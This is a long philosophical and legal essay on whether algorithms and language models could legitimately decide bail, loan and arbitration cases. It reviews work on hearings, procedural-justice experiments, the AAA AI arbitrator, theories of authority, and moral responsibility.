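A hearing gives the decision-maker information, such as the reason for a missed court date, and gives the person a chance to change the result. It can also show respect by treating the person as someone whose view of the case deserves an answer. These benefits can come separately. A lender that bought the woman's full employment history would have the information without having heard her. A magistrate who listens politely after reaching a decision is being courteous, but the person can no longer change the result.

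Lon Fuller, who wrote the story about the trapped explorers, thought that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because the parties take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that, on this view, a machine unable to respond to reasons could not hold a trial at all. They also cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks a court respects people by hearing them, because it treats them as having "a view or perspective of their own" on how the law applies to them.

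The California judge Curtis Karnow gives most weight to the chance to change the result. In *Algorithms and the persuadable judge*, Karnow (2020) imagines a litigant choosing between a judge with no known record of accuracy and an opaque algorithm that is right 95% of the time. He suggests that people tend to choose the judge because they believe their own case is unusual and want to argue the point. He argues that an algorithm cannot satisfy them because "only humans can be persuaded".

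That is true of a points table, but a language model's output depends on the text it receives, including the defendant's argument. Whether this counts as persuasion is partly a question of definition, but a court could test the practical effect by running each case with and without the defendant's submission to see how often the ruling changes, then substituting a bad argument written in the same confident tone. If the model's rulings change in response to both, it is too easily swayed, as the Irish researchers found of the models they tested.

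Linna and Linna think AI could manage repetitive small claims, with digital forms for each side's claims and objections and an appeal to a human judge. They worry that parties who understand AI would gain an unfair advantage. A form also helps only people who know what to put in it. The woman might never have thought to mention her old job, but a loan officer would probably have asked why she had changed employers. A lender can also use a language model to put such questions to every applicant.

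A written procedure may even remove a source of unfairness. In *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?*, Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy (2020) point out that a litigant's visible identity can trigger a judge's unconscious biases, and they hope that online proceedings will reduce the resulting differences between groups. This is a reason to change the hearing but not to replace the judge, since a human judge can also read written submissions.

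An algorithm could therefore gather the information and let the person influence the result, provided its designers allow submissions to affect the decision. Its ability to show respect is much more doubtful.

### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge should also be liable to judgment. An algorithm will never stand trial, so it does not meet this condition. Their main example is the jury trial, although they do not claim that juries arose for this reason. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day face a jury of other neighbours. This makes judging a form of self-rule, and gives the juror reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I". They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

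In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that the possibility of trading places makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. They regard this as a reason to leave some decisions to humans even if machines produced better results by every measure.

A forty-second hearing in which the magistrate never looks up still satisfies the formal requirement, because the police could arrest the magistrate too. But much of the requirement's benefit is lost, because the magistrate has spent no time imagining the defendant's position, which was supposed to encourage mercy. Even in a careful hearing, the two may find it hard to imagine trading places, since a salaried magistrate is far less likely than an unemployed 22-year-old to be charged with petty theft.

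Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to ends that a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. A democracy might then need role reversal only while its judges are human. One such end could be stopping people from imposing harsh rules that will never apply to them. A county could do this by making the officials who choose the bail threshold subject to it themselves. The reply is weaker if the point of role reversal is that citizens should judge one another, because no arrangement of machines can provide that.

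The argument has little force in lending because few people see a bank's refusal of a loan as an act of self-government, even though the loan officer may well need a loan one day.

### Respect and dignity

Susienka makes a stronger demand in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, arguing that a person facing a life-changing decision deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision will mean for their particular life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. Without it, the person does not receive *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are due simply as moral agents.

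On this account, an AI system cannot bear the moral weight because it has no emotions or self-consciousness, and does not share the human vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. The objection holds even if the system reaches the same decision as human experts would. It also holds if a judge merely reads out the system's ruling, because reporting a decision is not the same as endorsing it for this person. Susienka accepts that treating everybody alike, as AI courts might, is a kind of equality, but denies that it amounts to recognition, since nobody has seen the defendant as an equal in a vulnerable position.

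Whether a future system could be self-conscious is an open question. Susienka sees no reason to expect it, and argues that even a self-conscious system would lack the obligations people have to one another. The claim covers only some high-stakes decisions, particularly those where a role such as judge or doctor already creates duties towards the person. It therefore applies much more clearly to the man in jail than to the woman, who had no prior relationship with the lender.

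The argument is weak if the human hearing is perfunctory. A magistrate who signs ninety orders in a morning bears hardly any moral weight, so by Susienka's standard those defendants do not receive recognition respect either. Susienka can reply that the magistrate is failing at something a person could do, and that automation would mean giving up on doing better. This is a good reply if the county is willing to give its magistrates more time. Otherwise, replacing them would take little recognition away from defendants, who receive so little now.

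The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that human hearings protect dignity in overloaded systems. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes his view that appearing before someone who ranks you quickly may be "fraught with indignity". A powerful stranger discusses your failings in public and may dislike you, whereas a machine passes no personal judgement. Huq's point is persuasive about embarrassment, since the woman might well prefer software to a bank clerk who sighs over her card balances. It is less persuasive about jail, where the defendant may care more about whether anyone understood what the order would do to him.

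### Procedural justice

Psychologists have studied what people want from a hearing since the 1970s. Tom Tyler, the best known of them, studies *procedural justice*, which is how fair people think an authority's way of reaching decisions is, as distinct from how fair the results are. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler argued that people comply partly because they consider the law's procedures fair. Litigants who believe the process was fair are also more willing to accept the outcome. Whether they see it as fair depends largely on *voice*, the opportunity to put their side of the case.

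Some of this research counts against Karnow's explanation. In 1990 the psychologist Allan Lind and colleagues found that being allowed to speak made a procedure seem fairer to people, even when it was too late to change the decision (cited in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). People seem to value being acknowledged as well as having influence. But they also need to feel that someone has listened, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which speaking made a procedure seem less fair when the speakers had little influence.

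### The robot court experiments

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether these findings extend to machines. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 American adults, chosen to resemble the national population, and gave each of them one story about a man called John Smith, who lost in every version. In one version John wanted a $2,500 refund for a camera, in another he asked for bail on a drugs charge, and in the third he awaited sentence for manslaughter.

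The researchers randomly varied three features of the story. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. If the decision-maker was an algorithm, a hearing meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision was either easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

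Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and an intelligible decision by 0.31. A second experiment, in March 2021, presented only the bail story to 5,086 people. They rated the algorithm 0.58 points lower than the human, while a hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and an intelligible decision by 0.30.

In the second experiment, the two improvements together were worth about as much as the gap. An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an intelligible decision scored about the same as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It does not mean that the gap disappears when both follow the same procedure, as the average ratings from the second experiment show:

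| Procedure | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

Offsetting therefore helps an algorithm most when the algorithm would replace a very poor human procedure, such as an unexplained decision on paper. A court that already holds proper hearings would still be seen as less fair if it switched to an algorithm.

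Participants in the experiments thought a hearing before the algorithm was better than none. The results therefore do not fully support the common belief, expressed in The Nation (2026), that robot judges cannot reproduce "the feeling of having your argument heard and listened to". Participants may still have thought a hearing before the algorithm was worth less than one before a person. The hearing added 0.34 points less for the algorithm in the first experiment and 0.13 points less in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant.

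Chen and colleagues also asked why people rated the algorithm lower. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy account for 29% of the gap in the bail experiment and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Doubts about whether the decision-maker understood John account for 12%, and doubts about whether he had a voice for only 2%. If this is right, a good public record of accuracy might improve an algorithm's reputation more than a friendlier hearing would. The estimates assume that nothing unmeasured shaped both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, which is a strong assumption that the researchers could not check.

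The type of case mattered more than the type of judge. A human arbitrator who refused the camera refund scored 3.6, while an algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence scored 4.4. Participants may distrust private arbitration, or they may have believed John about the camera. Either way, people do not automatically consider a procedure fair because a human runs it.

### Courts and credit in newer studies

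*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up comprising two experiments with 7,651 participants, tested an arrangement in which a human judge sees an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. This arrangement removed the gap overall, even when the judge gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where a nominal check by a person makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable.

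*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a smaller experiment with 264 people, similarly found that participants rated decisions by AI judges as less fair than those by human judges, in both procedure and personal treatment, but rated joint decisions much like human ones. This result for joint decisions may not hold in every sensitive case, since people have sometimes rated them below decisions made by a person or a machine alone.

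In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach gave 4,250 participants three scenarios involving public decisions and found that giving reasons raised perceived fairness whether a human or a machine decided. A hearing also helps both kinds of decision-maker.

Surveys show that people are generally reluctant to let AI decide legal cases, but some groups object less than others. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites a representative German survey from 2025, covering 71 uses of AI, in which respondents considered deciding legal cases a high-risk use with little benefit to society. According to a review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a 2024 American study also found a general preference for human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than members of the majority did. This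 may be because people who expect unfair treatment from human judges have less to lose from replacing them.

Recent evidence on credit is scarcer. Wang and colleagues summarise two studies of loan decisions. In the 2023 study, people valued explanations and being able to contest a decision. In the 2022 study, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. If the woman is like them, she would rather have a quick and proper review of her job history than wait for a person to do it.

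The new experiment by Wang and colleagues concerns hiring, which, like consumer lending, involves private organisations screening large numbers of strangers. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of AI hiring systems. Involving a human in the decision made them 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, about the same effect as cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%. The right to have a human re-examine a rejection added 16 points.

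Job seekers valued such an appeal almost equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they valued it only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. The result fits the view that people value an appeal partly for its own sake, but there are other explanations. The descriptions omitted how often appeals succeeded, and job seekers may have assumed that a company with a careless system would handle appeals carelessly too.

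### What perceived fairness can establish

All these studies measure perceived legitimacy, mostly among people who read about an imaginary case. Someone facing three weeks in jail may react differently, and a fairness rating does not show whether that person would obey the order. The outcome may also matter. John Smith lost every time, but *For me or against me?* tries to explain conflicting findings about algorithms by asking whether the decision favoured the person.

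Attitudes can also change with habit. Huq expects that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to our children. The Regulatory Review cites eBay's fully automated dispute-resolution tool, whose users are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. An objection based only on present discomfort may therefore not last. But people can also get used to bad treatment, so growing acceptance would not prove the objection mistaken.

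High ratings do not prove that a procedure is fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia acknowledge that a government could hold long hearings before a machine that ignored everything said in them, or issue reassuring but false explanations. People who did not find out might rate the procedure highly. Someone has to check whether submissions ever change the decision to establish that a hearing is genuine.

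People's perceptions matter to legitimacy in one way, because showing respect depends partly on shared understanding. Removing a hat, for example, is respectful only where people see it that way. If defendants see a machine judge as a sign that nobody cared enough to look at their case, a county that knows this and installs one anyway gives them some reason to feel slighted. That reason would weaken as people became used to machines, but Susienka's objection would remain, because it depends on whether anyone appreciates what the decision means for the defendant, even if the defendant no longer expects anyone to.

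## The authority to decide

Listening to a defendant and understanding his situation can improve a decision, but they don't give anyone the right to make it. The public defender in Houston probably listened to the 22-year-old more closely than the magistrate did, and may have understood better what three weeks in jail would do to him. But the jailer would ignore a release order signed by the public defender.

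Philosophers usually trace the right to decide to one of three sources. A decision-maker may get better results than others would, the people affected may have agreed to accept its decisions, or a public may have authorised it through law. A supporter of automated decisions could appeal to any of these, since none obviously requires a human decision-maker.

### Better results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account that ties authority to results. In his view, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directions than by relying on your own judgement. A saver who picks shares badly has the same kind of reason to follow good investment software as to follow a good human adviser.

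This account doesn't fit bail well, because the order protects other people at the defendant's expense. A defender can reply that the defendant already has a duty to come to court, and that detention makes sure he fulfils it. But the same reasoning would allow anyone with a good enough forecast to detain him. The political philosopher David Estlund objects to this step from expertise to power, arguing that being right does not by itself put an expert in charge.

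Results also cannot determine who should decide when people disagree about which results are better. Suppose a county must choose between two bail software programs, one that prevents more missed court dates and one that jails fewer people. Whoever makes that choice must get the right to do so from something other than the results.

### Danaher and Chomanski on opaque government

Even a government with undoubted authority may lose legitimacy by delegating decisions to a system that people cannot understand. The philosopher John Danaher raised this worry in 2016 about *algocracy*, a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind official decisions and so constrain what officials and citizens can do. Another philosopher, Bartek Chomanski, reconstructs Danaher's argument roughly as follows.

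1. Algocracy relies on algorithms, and algorithms are opaque.
2. People cannot understand an opaque procedure or take an informed part in it.
3. A government's decisions are legitimate only if people can do both.
4. So algocracy undermines legitimacy.

Chomanski doubts that Danaher accepts all of this, and he weakens step 3. In his version, a lack of understanding counts against a decision's legitimacy but does not rule it out, so a government must justify using an opaque algorithm. Step 1 is too general as well, since some algorithms are simple enough to work out on paper and a legislature can order secret ones to be disclosed.

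Disclosure may not be enough, however. Chomanski imagines a city that must consult its residents before changing a law, but holds the meeting somewhere that people can reach only by helicopter. Everyone may attend, but the city has not really consulted those who cannot afford the trip. A government does something similar if it publishes an algorithm that people could understand only after long technical training. Most voters don't expect to face a bail hearing, so they have little reason to get that training, and many people who do face one lack the money and time for it.

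Chomanski then argues for the other side with stories about a queen who tries criminal cases. Ideally she would weigh the evidence and give her true reasons, but a realistic queen wants the nobles to like her and is harsher when she is hungry. In one story she takes advice from a court sage who never explains herself, and independent auditors find that this makes the queen more accurate. In another, the queen becomes more accurate still through experience that she cannot put into words. Chomanski expects us to welcome this, although the queen can no longer explain all her decisions. Finally, the auditors discover that the sage does better alone than the two do together, so the queen defers to the sage whenever they disagree. If deferring makes the queen exactly as accurate as experience did, and no less able to explain her decisions, Chomanski thinks we should accept it too.

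He concludes that opacity is not a major obstacle to legitimacy, because judges' stated reasons are unreliable and most voters already know little about government procedures. Danaher himself accepts that an understaffed tax office might do well to let algorithms recommend which returns to audit.

The stories show that people may reasonably give up some explanation for more accuracy. They show less about where authority comes from, because the queen has it in every story. The experienced queen still decides each case, while the deferring queen lets the sage settle every disagreement, and a subject could ask whether the crown entitles her to defer in this way. If the sage seized the throne and cited the auditors' findings, most people would call her a usurper, even though her decisions would be just as accurate.

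### Consent and the AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such cases, is testing how far that consent can support an AI decision-maker. In November 2025, the association and its international division announced that their "AI arbitrator" was available for two-party construction disputes that need no oral hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards, the binding decisions that end an arbitration.

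Both parties have to opt in, either in their contract or after the dispute begins. According to Dechert, another law firm, the system analyses each side's statement, identifies the claims, and takes in the exhibits and legal sources. It then writes a summary, which both parties check for accuracy. A specially trained human arbitrator reads the summary and the parties' comments, tells the system to produce a legal analysis and a draft award, and revises the draft. The arbitrator issues the award and is responsible for it.

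The association trained the system on its own past awards, drawn from about 1,400 cases according to Law360 (2025) or more than 1,500 according to Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases*. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports the association's claim that the tool can cut time by at least 20–25% and costs by at least 35–45%. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports a more optimistic projection, that a typical small case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75.

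All of these savings were forecasts, because as of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards. Quinn Emanuel attributes this partly to the need for both sides to agree. A builder who owes money and benefits from delay has little reason to choose a faster procedure once a dispute has started. In September 2025, AAA-ICDR promised to add other industries and larger claims in 2026. A later AAA notice still listed only construction disputes, with expansion expected later in 2026. The association has also launched a simulator that gives one party a non-binding prediction of the result, partly to let businesses try the system before committing to it.

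The slow start at least suggests that the consent is genuine, since businesses have been free to stay away. But they would be consenting to less than the name "AI arbitrator" implies, because a human arbitrator has to approve the award. If the arbitrator does more than sign, the system assists human judgement rather than replacing it. According to Law360, parties who challenge these awards are likely to ask whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgement. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance when the award contains no obvious errors. Parties who chose a human arbitrator can fairly complain if software in effect decided their case, because they never agreed to that.

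Two builders can agree to let software decide their dispute with no human involved, just as they can agree to toss a coin, and there seems to be no moral objection if both understand the risk. But their consent does not give the software power to take money from the loser's bank account. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to go to court. Courts usually enforce an arbitral award without rehearing the dispute because legislation requires them to. Arbitrators therefore rely on public authority as well as consent, and a legislature can decide which private decisions its courts will enforce.

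Consent is a much weaker basis for letting software decide bail. A county could offer defendants a choice between an immediate decision by software and a magistrate's decision two days later. Most people in a cell would probably choose the software, but their choice would show only that they wanted to get out. Even a free choice by the defendant would not be enough, because the decision also affects people he might harm if released, and they have not consented.

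### Coercing and refusing

The lender in the car loan example needed no authority over the applicant to turn her down, because a refusal, unlike a court order, left her as free as she was before she applied. But if a borrower stops paying, the lender generally needs a court order, and therefore the state's authority, to take money from her wages.

One bank's refusal does little harm if other banks judge applicants differently. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 20% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes were unrelated, all five would refuse the same good applicant with a probability of

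0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125

But if all five lenders buy the same score and use the same threshold, they make the same mistakes, and 625 of those 3,125 good applicants would be unable to borrow from any of them. Real lenders fall between these extremes, since they use different models but often consult the same credit records.

Each of the five lenders only declined to make a loan, but together they have shut some people out of credit, which no one decided to do and no public authorised. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), which is about perceived legitimacy, discusses a similar kind of power held by social media companies and search engines. Some companies have copied the procedures of courts, as Meta did when it set up a board to review its decisions about users' posts. Abiri argues that fair procedures can make a company's use of power less arbitrary but cannot justify its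 having so much power. He recommends binding public rules and ways for the people affected to challenge and influence them.

The argument applies less directly to credit, because lenders risk their own money and social media companies mostly do not. A lender surely needs no public mandate to refuse one applicant. But when nearly every lender uses the same score, that score works much like a public rule about who may borrow, and the public has a stronger claim to control it. Legislators could restrict the facts the score uses or require lenders to test for shared mistakes, without requiring a person to decide each application.

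### Huq on a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq asks whether anything could justify such a right against the state. He concentrates on decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on bail and welfare. People choose an algorithm's purpose and training data, so every automated decision involves some human choices. Huq therefore concludes that the right must mean that a person decides *after* the algorithm has classified someone.

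Huq examines four possible justifications for a right to a human decision and rejects them all. The simplest is that human decisions are more accurate. American constitutional law guarantees only a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not a correct result in every case. If algorithms make fewer mistakes overall, as he thinks they often do, accuracy counts in their favour. The judge in Dane County outperformed the Public Safety Assessment, but this is a reason to reject or improve that tool rather than to give everyone a right to a human decision.

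Another justification for a right to a human decision appeals to the interests of the person affected. Huq doubts that the law protects participation in legal proceedings for its own sake. Most defendants exercise their right to a lawyer by letting the lawyer speak for them, which suggests to him that the right protects their choice of representative. He also thinks that the hope of mercy cannot support a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy.

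People may also have information that the algorithm lacks. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but warns that a right to human review would also attract people whom the system had correctly refused. Reviewers cannot easily tell them apart from people who were wrongly refused, and wealthier or better-informed people may be more likely to appeal whether or not they deserve to win.

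Suppose an algorithm refuses 1,000 housing applicants, and 50 of the refusals are mistakes. Reviewers correct 30 of these but also approve 60 people who do not qualify. Errors rise from 50 to 80, which supports Huq. But if refusing a qualified family is three times as bad as housing an unqualified one, total harm falls from 150 units to 120. Whether review makes things worse therefore depends on how much each kind of mistake matters.

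Huq also replies that a flawed algorithm needs better data or a better design, which would help everyone it affects, including people who never appeal. This is a good reason to fix the algorithm, but a less satisfying answer to Taylor, who needs somewhere to live in the meantime.

A third group of justifications concerns how a state ought to act. One is that the state owes people reasons for what it does. Huq answers that it often gives none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that an algorithm's designers had reasons, which they built into it before anyone used it. Another is that the state owes people individual treatment. Huq thinks this objection has some force when a court assigns blame, but not when it makes a prediction.

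He illustrates the difference with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone relying on that statistic would believe the screen was blue even when it was red. A friend looking at the screen would see that it was red. Punishment deters people only if it depends on what they did, so a court should convict on evidence more like the friend's. A bail decision is about what someone will do, and Huq considers statistics a fair basis for that.

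The last justification concerns wider effects. Human decisions are slow and expensive, which may usefully restrain a government. Huq's example is a military that could use armed drones far more often if nobody had to approve each strike. He also accepts that machine learning may give governments and large companies too much power, but he doubts that individuals could correct this by each demanding a human decision. He prefers remedies such as regular audits and breaking up concentrations of power.

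Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. Besides being statistically calibrated, as risk tools must be, the algorithm would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the details for later work. Cary Coglianese, who reviews Huq's article favourably for The Regulatory Review, expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions where these are better than human ones.

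Huq argues convincingly that no single interest justifies a right to a human decision in every case. But somebody must have the right to impose even a well-calibrated decision, and Huq says much less about this question of authority, as he admits in a footnote. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan argues that the law has a moral claim to a citizen's allegiance only if the citizen can take part in its decisions as a responsible equal. Huq finds this unpersuasive as a general rule, but he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate and acknowledges that he cannot completely answer Allan's argument.

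Huq also excludes decisions with a moral element, because he thought machines could not make them for the foreseeable future. He was writing in 2020 about systems that predict outcomes. Language models now give moral and legal arguments on request, so it is harder to draw a boundary based on what machines can do.

### A chain that ends in a person

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that a government may not delegate certain decisions to an algorithm, however well it performs. These are decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement about a particular situation. A bail decision could fall into all four categories.

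Engin and colleagues are concerned with the chain that connects a decision to the public. In a parliamentary democracy, a civil servant answers to a minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters. They hold that each decision of this kind must come from a person who can bear responsibility for it and whom others can overrule or remove. An algorithm that checks another algorithm only makes the chain longer. They distinguish their position from Weizenbaum's because they do not claim that machines lack wisdom, and they would keep the rule even if machines made better decisions.

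They consider the reply that an algorithm's decisions are really human ones because people write the rules it follows. They answer that the decisions in question are those that nobody can fully specify in advance. This is a good answer for a judge who must decide what is reasonable in unusual circumstances. But their list also includes any use of coercive power, and some coercive decisions are easy to specify. A speed camera, for example, can trigger a fixed fine without anyone exercising judgement. Either their rule forbids automatic speeding fines, which few people would accept, or coercion alone does not make a decision non-delegable.

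The chain explains where an official's power comes from, since voters choose legislators and legislators create the office, but it does not by itself show that the last link must be a person. A red traffic light legally binds drivers although no official decides to stop each car. Engin and colleagues' case for a human decision-maker therefore depends on their claim that someone must be responsible for the particular decision, and not only for the rule behind it.

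### Could a legislature complete the chain?

A legislature might try to supply the missing authority by passing a statute. Suppose one American state releases everyone charged with a misdemeanour unless the Public Safety Assessment gives them a new-arrest score of 6, and jails those who score 6 until trial. The 22-year-old in Houston, with his score of 5, would go home. Suppose another state lets a language model set "reasonable conditions" for each defendant. Both statutes remove the magistrate, but the first delegates only the calculation of a score, while the second delegates the choice of conditions.

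Under the score statute, the legislators have decided what happens to people who score 6. The rule may be too harsh, but voters can read it and remove the legislators who passed it. Under the language model statute, nobody whom voters can remove has decided what counts as reasonable. The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that the people give a legislature the power to make laws, not to make legislators. A legislature that lets a model work out its own standard for thousands of defendants comes close to making the model a legislator.

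The effect of a fixed rule can change without a vote. If the company that produces a risk score updates its software, a score of 6 may come to mean something else, and the company will have changed who goes to jail. A legislature that wants to keep control would have to approve a particular version of the software and vote again on any change that affected the results.

The right legislature also has to act. Engin and colleagues point out that Scotland and Wales run their own health services, while the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules for AI systems in those services. They argue that authority over such a system must come from the level of government with the democratic mandate for the service, even if another level built the system. Similarly, a national agency does not acquire authority over a state's courts by designing an excellent bail tool.

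Some constitutional rules would limit what an ordinary statute could do. Huq thinks the American right to a jury trial would probably prevent a machine from deciding the facts on which guilt depends. He also reads the Loomis ruling as excluding fully automated bail decisions in Wisconsin, although the case concerned sentencing. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the authorities to bring an arrested suspect promptly before "a judge or other officer authorised by law to exercise judicial power", and a parliament could hardly satisfy this by classifying a program as an officer. European law is more permissive outside criminal justice, where the data protection regulation allows fully automated decisions if a member state's law authorises them and protects the interests of the people affected.

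A society could amend its constitution, so these limits do not settle the moral question. A more lasting difficulty is that courts are supposed to be independent of the legislature that creates them. A magistrate whose power comes from a statute can still find that the police arrested someone unlawfully, or that the statute itself violates the constitution. If the legislature also specifies the program that decides each case, the defendant loses a decision-maker who can rule against the government. Huq recognises that human decision-makers can limit lawmakers' power in this way, but he thinks a political system could put the same safeguard elsewhere.

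He may be right about the score statute. The legislature could let software apply the rule and have independent judges hear challenges to the arrest, the score or the law. An algorithm would then be authorised to make the first decision about a person's liberty, but a court would keep the authority to decide whether it was lawful. The language model statute would be harder to defend this way, because judges who had to check whether each set of conditions was reasonable would be deciding the cases themselves.

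## Moral responsibility for the decision

A legislature could authorise an algorithm to jail people without settling who is responsible when it jails the wrong person. When a magistrate makes that mistake, the obvious person to hold responsible is the magistrate. Someone who accepts the computational argument can object that the ruling is the output of a process in the magistrate's brain, so the magistrate had no more choice about it than a calculator has about the sum of 7 and 5. Since nobody blames a calculator, they would conclude that human judges have no responsibility that a court could lose by replacing them.

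### Responsibility in a mechanism

The challenge needs a further premise, usually that people are responsible for a decision only if they could have decided differently with everything before it, including the state of their brains, exactly the same. Nobody ever meets this condition if *determinism* is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A computation need not be deterministic, since a program can draw random numbers, but a ruling that depended on a random event in the magistrate's brain would be no more under the magistrate's control than a determined one.

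*Incompatibilists* think that nobody could be responsible if determinism were true. Many of them believe that people are responsible, and some conclude from this that people cannot be mechanisms. The philosopher Derk Pereboom holds that people deserve blame only if their decisions do not trace back to causes beyond their control. He doubts that anyone meets this condition, and concludes that nobody truly deserves blame. This conclusion applies equally to defendants, so it is hard to use against judges alone. A court that accepted it might still detain dangerous people, much as a health authority quarantines the sick, but it could not hold that a thief deserves punishment.

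*Compatibilists* think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, so they reject both conditions. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* describes a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt made famous. A neuroscientist stands ready to interfere with a man's brain if the man shows any sign that he won't do a certain thing. The man does it on his own initiative, so the neuroscientist never steps in. The man could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems fully responsible because he acted for his own reasons.

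John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory on such cases in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their account, people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. The process must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, and be able to act on them in at least some circumstances. Suppose the public defender at the Houston bail hearing had produced the returned envelope. If the magistrate, thinking as usual, would have recognised that a man who never got the letter did not ignore it, and would sometimes have released him, the magistrate is responsible for the actual order. A hypnotised magistrate who would have signed the order no matter what anyone said is not responsible. This difference holds even if both magistrates' brains are computers.

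In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson began instead from the ways people react to one another. He observed that we respond to other people's good will, ill will or indifference with gratitude, resentment and similar *reactive attitudes*. We drop our resentment if the person has an excuse, such as a magistrate who jails the wrong man because a clerk swapped two files. We also drop it if we cannot make ordinary demands of the person, as with a small child. In that case we take what Strawson called the *objective attitude*, and think about how to manage or train the person. Determinism would not give us either reason to drop resentment, because it does not imply that everyone acts by accident or is like a small child.

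An incompatibilist can reply that excuses work by showing that the person could not help what they did, and that if determinism is true, nobody can. Compatibilists answer that the swapped files excuse the magistrate because the order expressed no carelessness towards the man, whereas signing an order without reading it does express carelessness, whatever caused it. Philosophers have not settled this, but a court needs some way to tell the two magistrates apart, and compatibilism provides a way to do so.

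If the compatibilists are right, human judges can be responsible for their decisions even if they are computers, so being a computer does not disqualify a machine from responsibility either. A machine would be a candidate for responsibility if it responded to reasons in the right way and people could sensibly resent it and make demands of it.

Language models meet part of this standard. GPT-5 changed its answer in the car accident case when the governing law changed, which is one way of responding to a reason. But Fischer and Ravizza also require people to have come to see themselves as agents and as fair targets of other people's reactions. It is hard to say what would be evidence of this in a model, since a model can write a convincing apology on request. Strawson's account raises a similar doubt, because resentment is a reaction to how much someone cares about us, and nobody has established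 that any current system cares about a defendant. A points table does not qualify on either account. So for now the people involved with the algorithm have to bear whatever responsibility there is.

### Blame, liability and answerability

A person is *blameworthy* for a harm if they did wrong without an excuse and so deserve resentment or condemnation. They are *liable* if the law can punish them or make them pay. They are *answerable* if others can rightly ask them to explain and justify what they did, and to do something about it.

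A brewery may have to pay for a bottle that exploded despite every precaution, which makes it liable without being blameworthy. Kiener distinguishes answerability from both liability and blameworthiness with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but if he told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. They may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he was careful and could not stop in time.

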